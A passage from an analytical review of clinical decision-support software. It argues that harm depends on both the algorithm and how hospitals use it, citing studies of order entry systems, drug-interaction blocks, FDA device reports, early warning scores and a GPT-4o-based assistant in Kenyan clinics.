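Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, conclude that regulators should assess the system in which people use a product as well as the product itself. They build on an example from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which software monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen and warns a doctor when the patient is about to become unstable. After the manufacturer retrains the algorithm, it warns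 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate. A doctor who answers the earlier alert may find a patient who still looks well, and after a few such visits may start to discount the alerts, even though the algorithm's measured performance has improved, so only a test with real staff can show whether the new version helps.

Gerke and colleagues also describe a real case from the early 2000s, when the US government's health insurance programmes paid extra for computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A later study found that doctors performed no better with it, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it. Payment can also distort use, because a doctor who is formally free to overrule the software has little practical freedom if the insurer pays only for what it recommends.

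A regulator that fully adopted the system view would approve software one hospital at a time, after reviewing the hospital's staffing, training and workflow, and would repeat the review when any of these changed, even if the algorithm had not. Gerke and colleagues compare this to how Britain's fertility regulator licenses individual clinics for certain techniques. They concede that today's regulators could not do this and that it might hold back innovation, and they propose smaller steps, such as trials in the settings where staff will use the software.

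They still consider the type of algorithm relevant. They expect AI to behave less predictably in practice than a drug or an ordinary device, partly because doctors often cannot see how it reaches its recommendations and partly because it can keep learning. They also accept an odd implication of their reasoning, that a more autonomous system could be easier to evaluate because there would be fewer human reactions to predict.

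### Order entry that made some errors easier

If the way software is used can itself be dangerous, harm should sometimes occur even when the software makes no faulty prediction. The sociologist Ross Koppel and colleagues looked for such problems at a large American teaching hospital between 2002 and 2004. Doctors there typed their prescriptions into a computerised order entry system, which hospitals were adopting to prevent medication errors. The researchers interviewed staff, ran focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work, and surveyed 261 junior doctors. *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) lists 22 ways the system made errors more likely.

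One error involved an accurate display. The screen listed each drug in the units that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors who seldom prescribed a drug mistook these figures for a guide to its usual or smallest effective dose. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Koppel, 2005) reports that between 73% and 82% of the junior doctors had made this mistake at least once in the previous three months, and 10% to 14% said they made it every day.

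Other problems came from a poor match between the software and the hospital's routines. Doctors ordered a new drug in one process and cancelled the old one in another, so a patient could end up on both. Doctors needed a specialist's renewed approval to continue certain antibiotics beyond three days, but the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, and they wrote their orders on the computer. Of the doctors surveyed, 83% had seen at least one patient's antibiotics lapse unintentionally. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, some of which didn't show the patient's name, and 55% of the doctors had had trouble telling whose drugs they were ordering.

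The system contained little decision support that could have gone wrong. Warnings about drug interactions appeared only on the pharmacy's own computer, and warnings about allergies appeared after the doctor had placed the order. The study is therefore good evidence that software can create risk without a bad algorithm, but much weaker evidence of how much risk it creates. The doctors were recalling errors and near-errors, and the researchers did not count injuries or have a comparison group using paper. Koppel acknowledges that earlier studies had found 17% to 81% fewer medication errors with order entry, though most of those studies were limited too.

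American Medical News (2005) reported critics' objections that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied it at a single hospital, which had since stopped using it. Carolyn Clancy, who led the federal agency that funded the work, likewise warned in *Patient Safety/Quality* that results from one hospital and one product might not apply to the whole industry. Koppel told American Medical News that programmers had written the system and could rewrite it to suit medical practice better. His reply complicates the division between software and use, because the doctors misread the doses but a programmer could have prevented the error by labelling the column.

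### A block on a dangerous drug pair

A second study from the University of Pennsylvania tested a rule against prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely than warfarin alone. Pharmacists at the university's hospital already phoned any doctor who prescribed the two together, but some doctors went ahead anyway. Brian Strom and colleagues replaced the phone call with a nearly hard stop, an alert that blocks the order unless the doctor takes deliberately inconvenient steps to override it.

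Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe the trial, which began in August 2006 at two hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners to the block or to the usual phone call. Those assigned to the block saw an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To override it, they could ring the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

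The block changed what doctors did. In the group with the block, doctors responded well to 111 of 194 alerts (57%), meaning they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the other group, the computer recorded when an alert would have fired, and doctors did not reorder the drug in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though a difference remained at the end.

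The researchers also checked each month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed and found four, all in the group with the block. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The university's ethics board judged these cases serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the alert would work that it did not want to withhold the alert from the comparison group.

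Accounts of the harm differ. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, announced that the delays injured none of the four patients, and Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The records support the more cautious account, that the delays endangered patients but caused no identifiable injury. The trial also did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so the balance of benefit and harm is unknown. The alerts involved only 52 patients in that group, so four dangerous delays is a high number.

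The case is persuasive support for the sociotechnical view because the rule was medically sound. Strom considered this drug interaction one of the very few that clearly matter. When the rule was enforced by a phone call, too many risky prescriptions went through, and when it was enforced by a block, it also delayed necessary ones. Later trials test the same idea more broadly by keeping one algorithm and changing how its output is presented.

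The case also raises problems for that view. A block is more than advice, because the order fails unless someone intervenes, so the software itself causes part of the harm. A better rule might also have avoided the problem. The message included an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but not for those who urgently needed warfarin, and two of the four patients missed their warfarin. Someone who blames the algorithm could fairly say the rule was missing a condition.

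### Reports of harm to the US regulator

Two studies at one university can show that the way output is used sometimes causes danger, but not how often. People usually estimate frequency from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to it, and anyone else may do so. In 2023, Australian researchers published an analysis of MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning. They collected the names of 508 products from earlier lists, searched for reports from January 2015 to October 2021, and kept only devices whose documents or marketing confirmed the use of machine learning. That left 266 reports on 25 devices.

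Two researchers independently classified the main cause and the worst consequence of each event. Device problems were technical failures at any stage from capturing the data to displaying the result. Use problems were mistakes in operating a device, or uses its makers had not intended.

| Main cause | Reports with harm | Reports without harm | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problem | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
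| Device problem | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |
| All reports | 43 | 223 | 266 | 16% |

Device problems made up 93% of the reports and use problems 7%, but a report of a use problem was 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). In the clearest examples, five people had heart attacks while a heart monitor sold to consumers classified their heart rhythm as normal. The readings may have been right, because a heart attack does not always disturb the rhythm, and the device was made to detect only rhythm problems. One of the five put off seeking emergency care because of the reading.

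The ratio of 4.2 is limited evidence for worrying less about algorithms and more about users, though it is often used that way. Even if the ratio is accurate, it describes how serious the reported use problems were, and device problems still accounted for 33 of the 43 harmful events. There were only 18 use problems in total, so reclassifying three or four of them would change the ratio noticeably.

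A larger difficulty is that the researchers compared the harm from use problems with the harm from algorithm errors and broken machinery combined. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports (69%), mostly because of mechanical faults such as moving arms, loose compression plates and scans that stopped halfway. Of the 43 harmful events, 23 consisted of extra X-ray exposure, typically because staff had to repeat a scan, and in three others moving machinery struck a patient. A mammography machine without machine learning could have caused the same harm. The researchers traced only 25 of the 266 events to errors in an algorithm.

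The ratio would still be roughly four or five without the mammography machine, because about 14% of the reports about that machine involved harm, close to the rate for device problems as a whole. But the ratio mainly compares misuse with hardware faults, and nobody doubts that misuse can be worse than a scanner that will not start.

### How reporting shapes the numbers

The reporting rules could produce a high ratio by themselves. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it could cause death or serious injury the next time, but a user's mistake that hurts nobody will often go unnoticed or unreported. Suppose users make 100 mistakes with a device and 10 of those mistakes injure a patient. If all 10 injuries are reported but only 8 of the harmless mistakes are, 10 of the 18 reports, or 56%, will involve harm, although the true rate was 10%. Nobody knows how many harmless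 mistakes are missing from MAUDE, so the ratio can't be corrected for them.

The people who write the reports also have an interest in the result. Manufacturers sent 241 of the 266, and several blamed the user and insisted that the device had worked as designed. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and found user errors filed as malfunctions. In one case, a man had put expired test strips into his blood glucose meter. The paper also describes a heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient, who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software. The Australian researchers had counted a similar false negative as an algorithm error.

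The larger collection is no more representative than the smaller one. A system for identifying microbes and a consumer glucose meter account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but the four largest product categories in their breakdown add up to 82%. No report gives the location of the event, and 73% do not state whether the person reporting was a health professional. Only two reports are classed as deaths, and the families or the company considered both deaths unrelated to the device. There is also no record of how often people use each device, so a product may have many reports because it is dangerous, because it is widely used, or because its maker is unusually diligent about reporting problems.

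For decision support, the most serious reporting gap concerns wrong predictions. Babic and colleagues ask whether a device has malfunctioned if it gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. It may not have, since a well-calibrated model should be wrong about one such patient in five. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the model is clearly wrong, but no single case reveals this, and MAUDE collects single cases. Staff at Michigan could have noticed individual cases that Epic's sepsis model missed, but it took a large study to establish the pattern. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and Babic and colleagues note that nobody would normally report this.

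MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, also misses some errors in how doctors use a model's output. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that correctly reports a patient's diabetes risk as log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its weights. Most people cannot convert log-odds into a probability in their heads, so doctors could repeatedly misjudge patients' risk even though the algorithm worked correctly.

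Recall data slightly favour the view that risk depends on use. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries. Devices with reported usage problems had an estimated 3.3 times the hazard of recall, with a 95% credible interval from 0.97 to 10.71, which just includes no difference. The raw recall rates are closer together, at 12 of 31 devices with usage problems, 10 of 26 with output problems and 11 of 38 with software problems. Reports too vague to classify were linked to recalls nearly as strongly as usage problems were.

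The mix of reports may also be changing. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counts at least 1,357 AI devices that the FDA has authorised, double the number through 2022. Newer reports include a heart monitor that allegedly overlooked abnormal beats and an ultrasound system that allegedly misidentified parts of a fetus. If the allegations are true, both were algorithm errors.

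The Australian analysis shows that misuse of machine-learning devices has harmed people, and that a search confined to algorithm errors would have missed those cases. It can't be used to compare learned models with written rules, because every device in it used machine learning. It also provides little evidence about ward alerts, since none of its device categories covers sepsis prediction or drug-interaction warnings. The closest category is software for calculating drug doses, which had five reports. In one, a user gave the insulin that the program recommended but not the carbohydrate that was supposed to go with it, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. In another, an anonymous writer alleged that an insulin program had lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively and that one of them had died, but gave no details that the manufacturer could confirm.

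## The case that algorithm and use cannot be judged separately

When the patient got the recommended insulin without the carbohydrate, one could blame the user for following only half of the program's advice, or the program for giving advice that was dangerous when half followed. Some people think this argument over blame is misguided, because the danger came from the combination of the advice and how it was followed. They think that the algorithm limits which uses are workable, and that the way a hospital uses an algorithm changes how well it performs.

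### Two algorithms and two ways of using them

Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. It can install a written rule or a learned model, and either would flag 16 of the 20 (a sensitivity of 80%). The rule has a specificity of 85% and, like the system in the earlier PPV example, raises 163 alerts, 147 of them false. The model has a specificity of 95% and raises 65 alerts, 49 of them false. These numbers are invented, and the argument would be the same if the rule were more specific than the model.

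The hospital can also choose where to send the alerts: to the ward's screens, where staff act on 30% of them, or to a dedicated team that has time to review 70 and picks 70 at random if there are more. Patients whose alerts the team does not review get no help.

| Patients helped, out of 20 who will deteriorate | Ordinary alerts | Review team |
|---|---|---|
| Rule (163 alerts) | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Model (65 alerts) | 4.8 | 16 |

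Replacing the rule with the model helps no additional patients when staff receive ordinary alerts, although it spares them 98 alerts. When the team reviews the alerts, the same replacement helps 9.1 more patients. A team that can review every alert finds all the true cases the algorithm flagged, so only sensitivity matters. If there are more alerts than the team can review, the number of true cases it finds is its capacity multiplied by the PPV (70 × 16/163 = 6.9 for the rule), so false alarms reduce that number.

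A hospital that replaces the rule with the model, and ordinary alerts with the team, helps 11.2 more patients. If it installs the model first, it helps no more patients until it adds the team, so the whole gain seems to come from the team. If it sets up the team first, the team adds 2.1 patients and the model then adds 9.1, so about four fifths of the gain seems to come from the model. Averaging the two orders attributes 41% of the gain to the model and 59% to the team, but those shares hold only for a team of this size. A team that could review 163 alerts would find all 16 cases with either algorithm, and the model's share would be zero.

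A very small team that could review only 20 alerts would find 4.9 cases with the model, about as many as ordinary alerts, but only 2.0 with the rule. Setting up such a team would therefore harm patients in a hospital that uses the rule but not in one that uses the model.

Staff who receive 163 alerts would probably act on a smaller share of them than staff who receive 65, so assuming 30% for both favours the rule. The example also assumes that staff choose at random which alerts to act on, which a real team would avoid if it could. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* recommends ranking patients by urgency when an algorithm flags several at once, and notes that a ranking can also identify at-risk patients who fall below the threshold. A team can rank patients by a probability or a point score such as NEWS2, but not by a rule that only outputs yes or no, so the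 form of the output also limits how a hospital can use it.

### Staff capacity and net benefit

Researchers have a standard way to weigh the cases an algorithm catches against its false alarms, called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the risk at which a clinician would be undecided about acting. If p is 5%, the clinician thinks catching one true case is worth 19 false alarms. With unlimited staff, the rule in the example has a net benefit of 16 − 147/19, or 8.3 per 1,000 patients, and the model has 13.4. If the team can review only 70 alerts, the rule's net benefit falls to 3.5 and the model's doesn't change.

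*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for calculating a model's realized net benefit, the benefit left after limits such as bed shortages, before a hospital starts using the model. Its case studies use a hypothetical model for deciding who goes to intensive care when only three beds are free. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then reduces the net benefit by more. The best way to allocate beds also changes, so a risk threshold that suits a hospital with plenty of beds may be wrong for one with three.

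*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) applied similar reasoning to a model that Stanford's hospital planned to use, a gradient-boosted predictor of death within 12 months. A high score was to prompt doctors to offer advance care planning, a conversation about what treatment the patient would want when seriously ill. The Stanford researchers kept the model fixed and simulated 5,000 days on the general medicine service under different conditions. The hospital got just under half of the best-case benefit if doctors had time for only one such conversation a day, and nearly all of it if they had time for five.

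Length of stay also mattered, because 57% of stays lasted three days or less and the conversations often took days to arrange. With three conversations a day, an average of two days to complete each one and a 10% refusal rate, the benefit was about two thirds of the best case. Following up missed patients after they went home, and succeeding half the time, raised the benefit to 76% of the best case. At every starting level of staffing, this outpatient follow-up increased the benefit more than one extra hospital conversation a day did.

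These percentages describe savings in health spending, which Jung and colleagues used as a stand-in because they could not measure whether patients got the care they wanted. The simulation also leaves out part of the interaction between the model and doctors' capacity, because it limited how many correctly flagged patients doctors could see each day but did not count false alarms toward that limit. On a real ward, false alarms would also take up doctors' time, so a less precise model would do worse than the simulation suggests.

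*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models this competition for staff time, based on a workflow at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system. A physician assistant can check a limited number of patients per shift, in order of arrival, including those with new alerts, those already under treatment and those staff have identified without the software. A false alarm can therefore delay treatment for someone the algorithm never flagged, and a measure of the algorithm's accuracy would not include that patient.

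Capacity sometimes matters less. An article from Stanford gives the example of a common equation for heart disease risk, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. Statins are widely available, so a hospital can act on nearly every prediction. Capacity is a much tighter limit in British general practice. One doctor interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* said that for a practice with no capacity to respond, a prediction tool "just is another burden".

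The same algorithm can also be suitable for a use in one place but not in another. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days from the first six hours of data in intensive care. To catch 90% of deaths in one database, staff would have to review 37 of every 100 patients. In another, they would have to review 75, which the researchers considered impractical. If staff could review only 10 of every 100, the model would find 52% of deaths in the first database and 34% in the second. An older score, APACHE IVa, was much more accurate in the second database, but it needs 24 hours of data, so a doctor could not use it at hour six.

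### How a successful warning can make a model look wrong

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how using an algorithm can change its measured accuracy even if nobody edits it. Developers fit a model to data from patients who were treated without it. If a hospital then acts on the model's warnings and prevents some of the bad outcomes, the predictions no longer match what happens.

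If prompt treatment prevents deterioration in three quarters of the true cases that staff respond to, the review team in the example, which responds to all 16 true cases the learned model flags, prevents 12. The records then show eight patients who deteriorated, four of whom the model had flagged. Its sensitivity appears to have dropped from 80% to 50%, and its PPV from 25% to 6%. At a hospital with ordinary alerts, staff respond to 4.8 true cases and prevent 3.6, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 76%. The hospital that prevents more deterioration therefore measures lower performance for the same model, and might switch it off.

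Retraining can make this misleading measurement dangerous. Patients with fast breathing and falling blood pressure set off alerts, received early treatment and mostly recovered. A model retrained on their records associates these signs with fairly low risk and gives later patients who have them lower scores. Those patients get no alert and so miss the treatment that made the earlier patients look safe. The pneumonia models linked asthma to lower risk through a similar process, but doctors had created that misleading pattern without a model's help, whereas here the model's own alerts help create it.

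Installing one model can affect the later performance of that model and others. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* summarises research on this effect, conducted with the Icahn School of Medicine in New York. A sepsis alert that leads to earlier antibiotics, for example, changes the records a hospital might use to build a model that predicts death. The researchers want hospitals to record which patients a prediction has affected, so that later developers can take the treatment into account.

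This argument can also be used to excuse a bad model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, suggest that it could help explain results such as the poor accuracy of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. The Michigan figures make that explanation unlikely. Successful treatment could make correct alerts look like false alarms, but it could not produce the 1,709 sepsis cases that the model failed to flag. For the model's true sensitivity to have been 80%, its alerts would have had to prevent sepsis in about 6,000 of the 6,128 flagged hospitalisations in which sepsis did not occur.

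### How a prediction can make itself come true

Van Amsterdam and colleagues mainly discuss the opposite case, in which a harmful use makes a model look good. They imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model is accurate. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would gain most from it.

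In an invented example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours live at least six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 live that long with radiotherapy and 30 without it. The model's AUROC is 0.60 while everyone is treated. If the hospital then uses the model to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months. The AUROC rises to 0.70 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the project was going well.

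Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not rare in a simple setting. They assume one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. If the treatment helps every group and the hospital gives it to patients with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUROC cannot fall after installation. Whether a change in AUROC indicates benefit or harm then depends on what the hospital did before and on whom it now treats. Across the combinations they list, patients benefit in half the cases where AUROC rises and are harmed in the other half, and the same is true where it falls.

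They reach a similar result for calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks. If a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference, so the model has not helped anyone through that treatment.

The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, and the proofs leave out much of ordinary practice, where doctors already treat some patients and not others. With most ward alerts, a high score also leads to more care, not less. The risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy is greater when a poor prediction leads to less care, as when intensive care beds are short. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

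### Whether written rules are exempt

Written rules can also produce self-fulfilling predictions. The proof applies to any score with a threshold, whether or not the score is accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the real example of the Manchester score, a 1980s prognostic score for small-cell lung cancer that doctors use to avoid over-treating patients who are expected to do badly. They do not show that the score has harmed anyone, but it has the features that make such harm possible.

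A successful rule can look wrong too. If staff call a critical-care team because a patient has a NEWS2 score of 7, and the patient recovers, a later study of the records may count the alert as false.

The types of algorithm differ most in how they are retrained. Nobody retrains a written rule automatically, and an expert who revises one may know that patients with dangerous signs survived because they were treated. The decision-tree score's developers used such knowledge when they gave points for severe hypothermia despite contrary evidence in their own data. A learned model with fixed weights has the same protection until someone refits it, so the risk depends on how a hospital updates an algorithm and whether anyone checks the result. Written rules can also distort learned models, because a hospital that has responded to NEWS alerts for years will train every new model on patients whose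 outcomes those alerts have changed.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health's experience in Nairobi shows how an algorithm and its use can develop together. Penda's decision trees, introduced in 2019 and 2020, did well at their narrow task. Within a year, alongside other efforts to improve quality, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, could comment on any kind of visit, but clinicians had to click a button for its advice. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

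Version 2 runs in the background and checks the notes whenever a clinician moves on from an important field. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes how the clinics' routines shaped this design. Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Late advice was no use to clinicians, so Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason at greater length, which would have been worse in that workflow despite being more capable.

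In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main period. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

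The first month went less well. AI Consult also ran in the comparison group, with its output hidden from clinicians, so Penda could measure the share of visits in each group in which the final output was red, the most serious warning. This share started at 35–40% in both groups, which suggests that many clinicians with the tool were not seeing the red warnings or not acting on them. From March, Penda managed the rollout actively. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and Penda gave clinicians their own figures and their rank among their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

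| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction under active management (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The difference between these columns may not be the effect of management. The confidence intervals overlap, the reduction in investigation errors became slightly smaller, and the software changed along with the management. During the first month, Penda was still rewriting the model's instructions, responses were slow when many clinicians used the system at once, and red alerts did not always appear. One infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died that month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts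 recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters judged written notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. Pairs of raters reached only fair agreement, on the usual statistical scale, about what counted as an error. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. About a week later, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

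The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested a nearly identical tool without extra incentives or enforcement, and found no significant difference in treatment failure. Experts again preferred the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The low uptake may have hidden some benefit, but the trial cannot show that active management would have revealed it, and the earlier study did not find a clear benefit to patients either.

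### Whether "both matter" says anything

The three positions predict different results, which answers the possible objection that the third is empty because everyone already agrees that both the algorithm and its use matter. If the type of algorithm determines the risk, a hospital that replaces a bad algorithm with a good one should gain about as much whatever its workflow. If use determines the risk, a better workflow should help about equally with any reasonable algorithm. If the two interact, the gain from a new algorithm should vary between hospitals, and their staffing should predict how.

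For instance, a model with fewer false alarms should help most where staff cannot check every alert, and hardly at all where they can. A staffing change that helps with one algorithm should sometimes do harm with another, as the team of 20 did in the example. Among hospitals that install the same alert, its measured accuracy should fall most at those that respond to it best. Someone who looked only at the algorithm would attribute the fall to dataset shift and might retrain the model, which could make things worse.

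Some failures come from the algorithm alone or from its use alone. While the Boston reminder about lead tests was not firing, no workflow could have made it useful. Even a good algorithm does not help in a hospital where nobody reads its output. The view that algorithm and use cannot be judged separately applies most to algorithms that work reasonably well in hospitals that respond to them reasonably often.

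A trial could test this directly by randomly assigning hospitals to the four combinations in the example. Researchers would measure how much the model improves on the rule with the review team, then subtract how much it improves on the rule with ordinary alerts. In the example, the difference is 9.1 patients per 1,000. If the trial found a difference close to zero, people could judge the algorithm and workflow separately. But detecting a modest effect on rare, serious outcomes would already take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that two outside academics ran for the later Kenyan trial. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many patients as detecting an equally large effect of the algorithm alone.

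## Rules and learned models compared on the same task

Researchers can compare the accuracy of two algorithms on past records, without changing anyone's care. To compare harm, a hospital has to use one algorithm in treating some patients and the other in treating the rest, which hospitals have rarely done.

### Six early warning scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* covers 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System, in the north-eastern United States, between March 2019 and November 2023. In 16,693 of these stays (4.6%), the patient died on a ward or went directly from a ward to intensive care.

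Nurses can work out three of the six scores by hand: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three are commercial products that the researchers class as AI: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index.

To compare the scores fairly, the researchers matched the others to NEWS at the two levels that trigger action. A NEWS of 5 or more identified 51.5% of the readings taken in the 24 hours before a deterioration, so for each of the other scores they chose the threshold closest to that sensitivity. For the emergency level, a NEWS of 7, they matched specificity (98.5%) instead.

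| Score | Type | AUROC | PPV, matched to a NEWS of 5 | PPV, matched to a NEWS of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned model | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | Hand-scored | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | Hand-scored | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | Learned model | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned model | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | Hand-scored | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% |

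The best-performing score was a learned model and the worst was hand-scored, but algorithm type does not explain the order in between. NEWS, which is hand-scored, had a higher AUROC than the Epic index, a learned model, at all seven hospitals. The AUROC gap between the best and worst learned models (0.087) was wider than the gap between eCART and NEWS (0.066).

A hospital that replaced NEWS with a learned model could do better or worse, depending on the model. At the lower level, eCART would have flagged 73,761 stays and NEWS 115,301, a difference of about 24 patients a day across the seven hospitals. eCART would have missed only 66 more deteriorations than NEWS. The Epic index would have flagged 6,170 more stays than NEWS and missed 370 more deteriorations. If staff think catching one true case is worth 19 false alarms, the net benefit per 1,000 stays is about 30 for eCART, 24 for NEWS and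 22 for the Epic index.

The PPVs in the table are per reading, and the order changes if one counts patients instead. At the emergency level, 24% of the patients flagged by the Epic index deteriorated, compared with 22% of those flagged by NEWS. But the Epic index flagged fewer patients and caught only 54% of the deteriorations, while NEWS caught 67%.

At the emergency level, the median warning came 11 hours ahead for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index. The researchers entered zero hours for every deterioration that a score missed, so a score that misses nearly half of them will usually have a median close to zero, however early its other warnings come. The Epic index's one-hour median therefore mostly reflects its low sensitivity, and is weak evidence that the warnings it does give come late.

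The researchers give two likely reasons for eCART's lead. Gradient boosting handles missing values and combinations of signs well, and eCART also has dozens of extra inputs, including trends. None of the other five scores includes two of eCART's most heavily weighted inputs, the highest respiratory rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours. But an expert could easily write a point score that includes the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours. Unless someone tests a score like that against eCART, it is hard to know how much of the lead comes from learning the weights and how much from having more information.

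Dana Edelson, who led the study, owns part of AgileMD, the company that sells eCART. Edelson and Matthew Churpek, who worked on the statistical analysis, receive patent royalties from eCART. The US National Institutes of Health funded the study.

However, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in other studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. Those studies defined deterioration differently, and Vanderbilt's definition included calls to the rapid response team. If doctors there called the team because of a high Epic score, the score would look more accurate than it was.

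The Yale study could have a related problem, because its hospitals calculated the Epic and Rothman scores during care, while the researchers calculated the other four afterwards. If staff prevented a deterioration because of an Epic score, that score would count as a false alarm. This effect was probably small, since rapid response nurses received mobile alerts at four of the hospitals but not at the other three, and the scores ranked similarly in both groups.

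### Medication warnings

MedAware, an Israeli company, sells software that looks for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. A drug-interaction rule can miss an order a doctor enters for the wrong patient, because the drug may not interact with anything, even though the order may be very unusual for someone with that patient's diagnoses. The software also keeps checking after the drug is dispensed, and can warn a doctor if new blood results make the drug riskier.

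MedAware advertises that its system produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than an older rule-based one and "more than 8 times as many changes in prescribing". The figures for its own system come from Sheba Medical Center, near Tel Aviv. Siwicki reports in *Sheba Medical Center validates machine learning-based meds decision support tech* that doctors there assessed every alert on one medical ward over 16 months. The system flagged 0.4% of prescriptions. The doctors judged 89% of the alerts accurate and 80% clinically useful, and 43% led to a change in orders.

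The figures for the older system are identical to those in *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts for electronic prescriptions among hospitalized patients* (Zenziper Straichman, Kurnik and colleagues, 2017), which covers 390,841 prescriptions from 2013 in 18 departments of Israel's largest tertiary hospital. The rules raised at least one alert for 37.1% of the prescriptions, and doctors accepted 5.3% of the alerts. The company therefore seems to be comparing different wards in different years, not two systems checking the same prescriptions.

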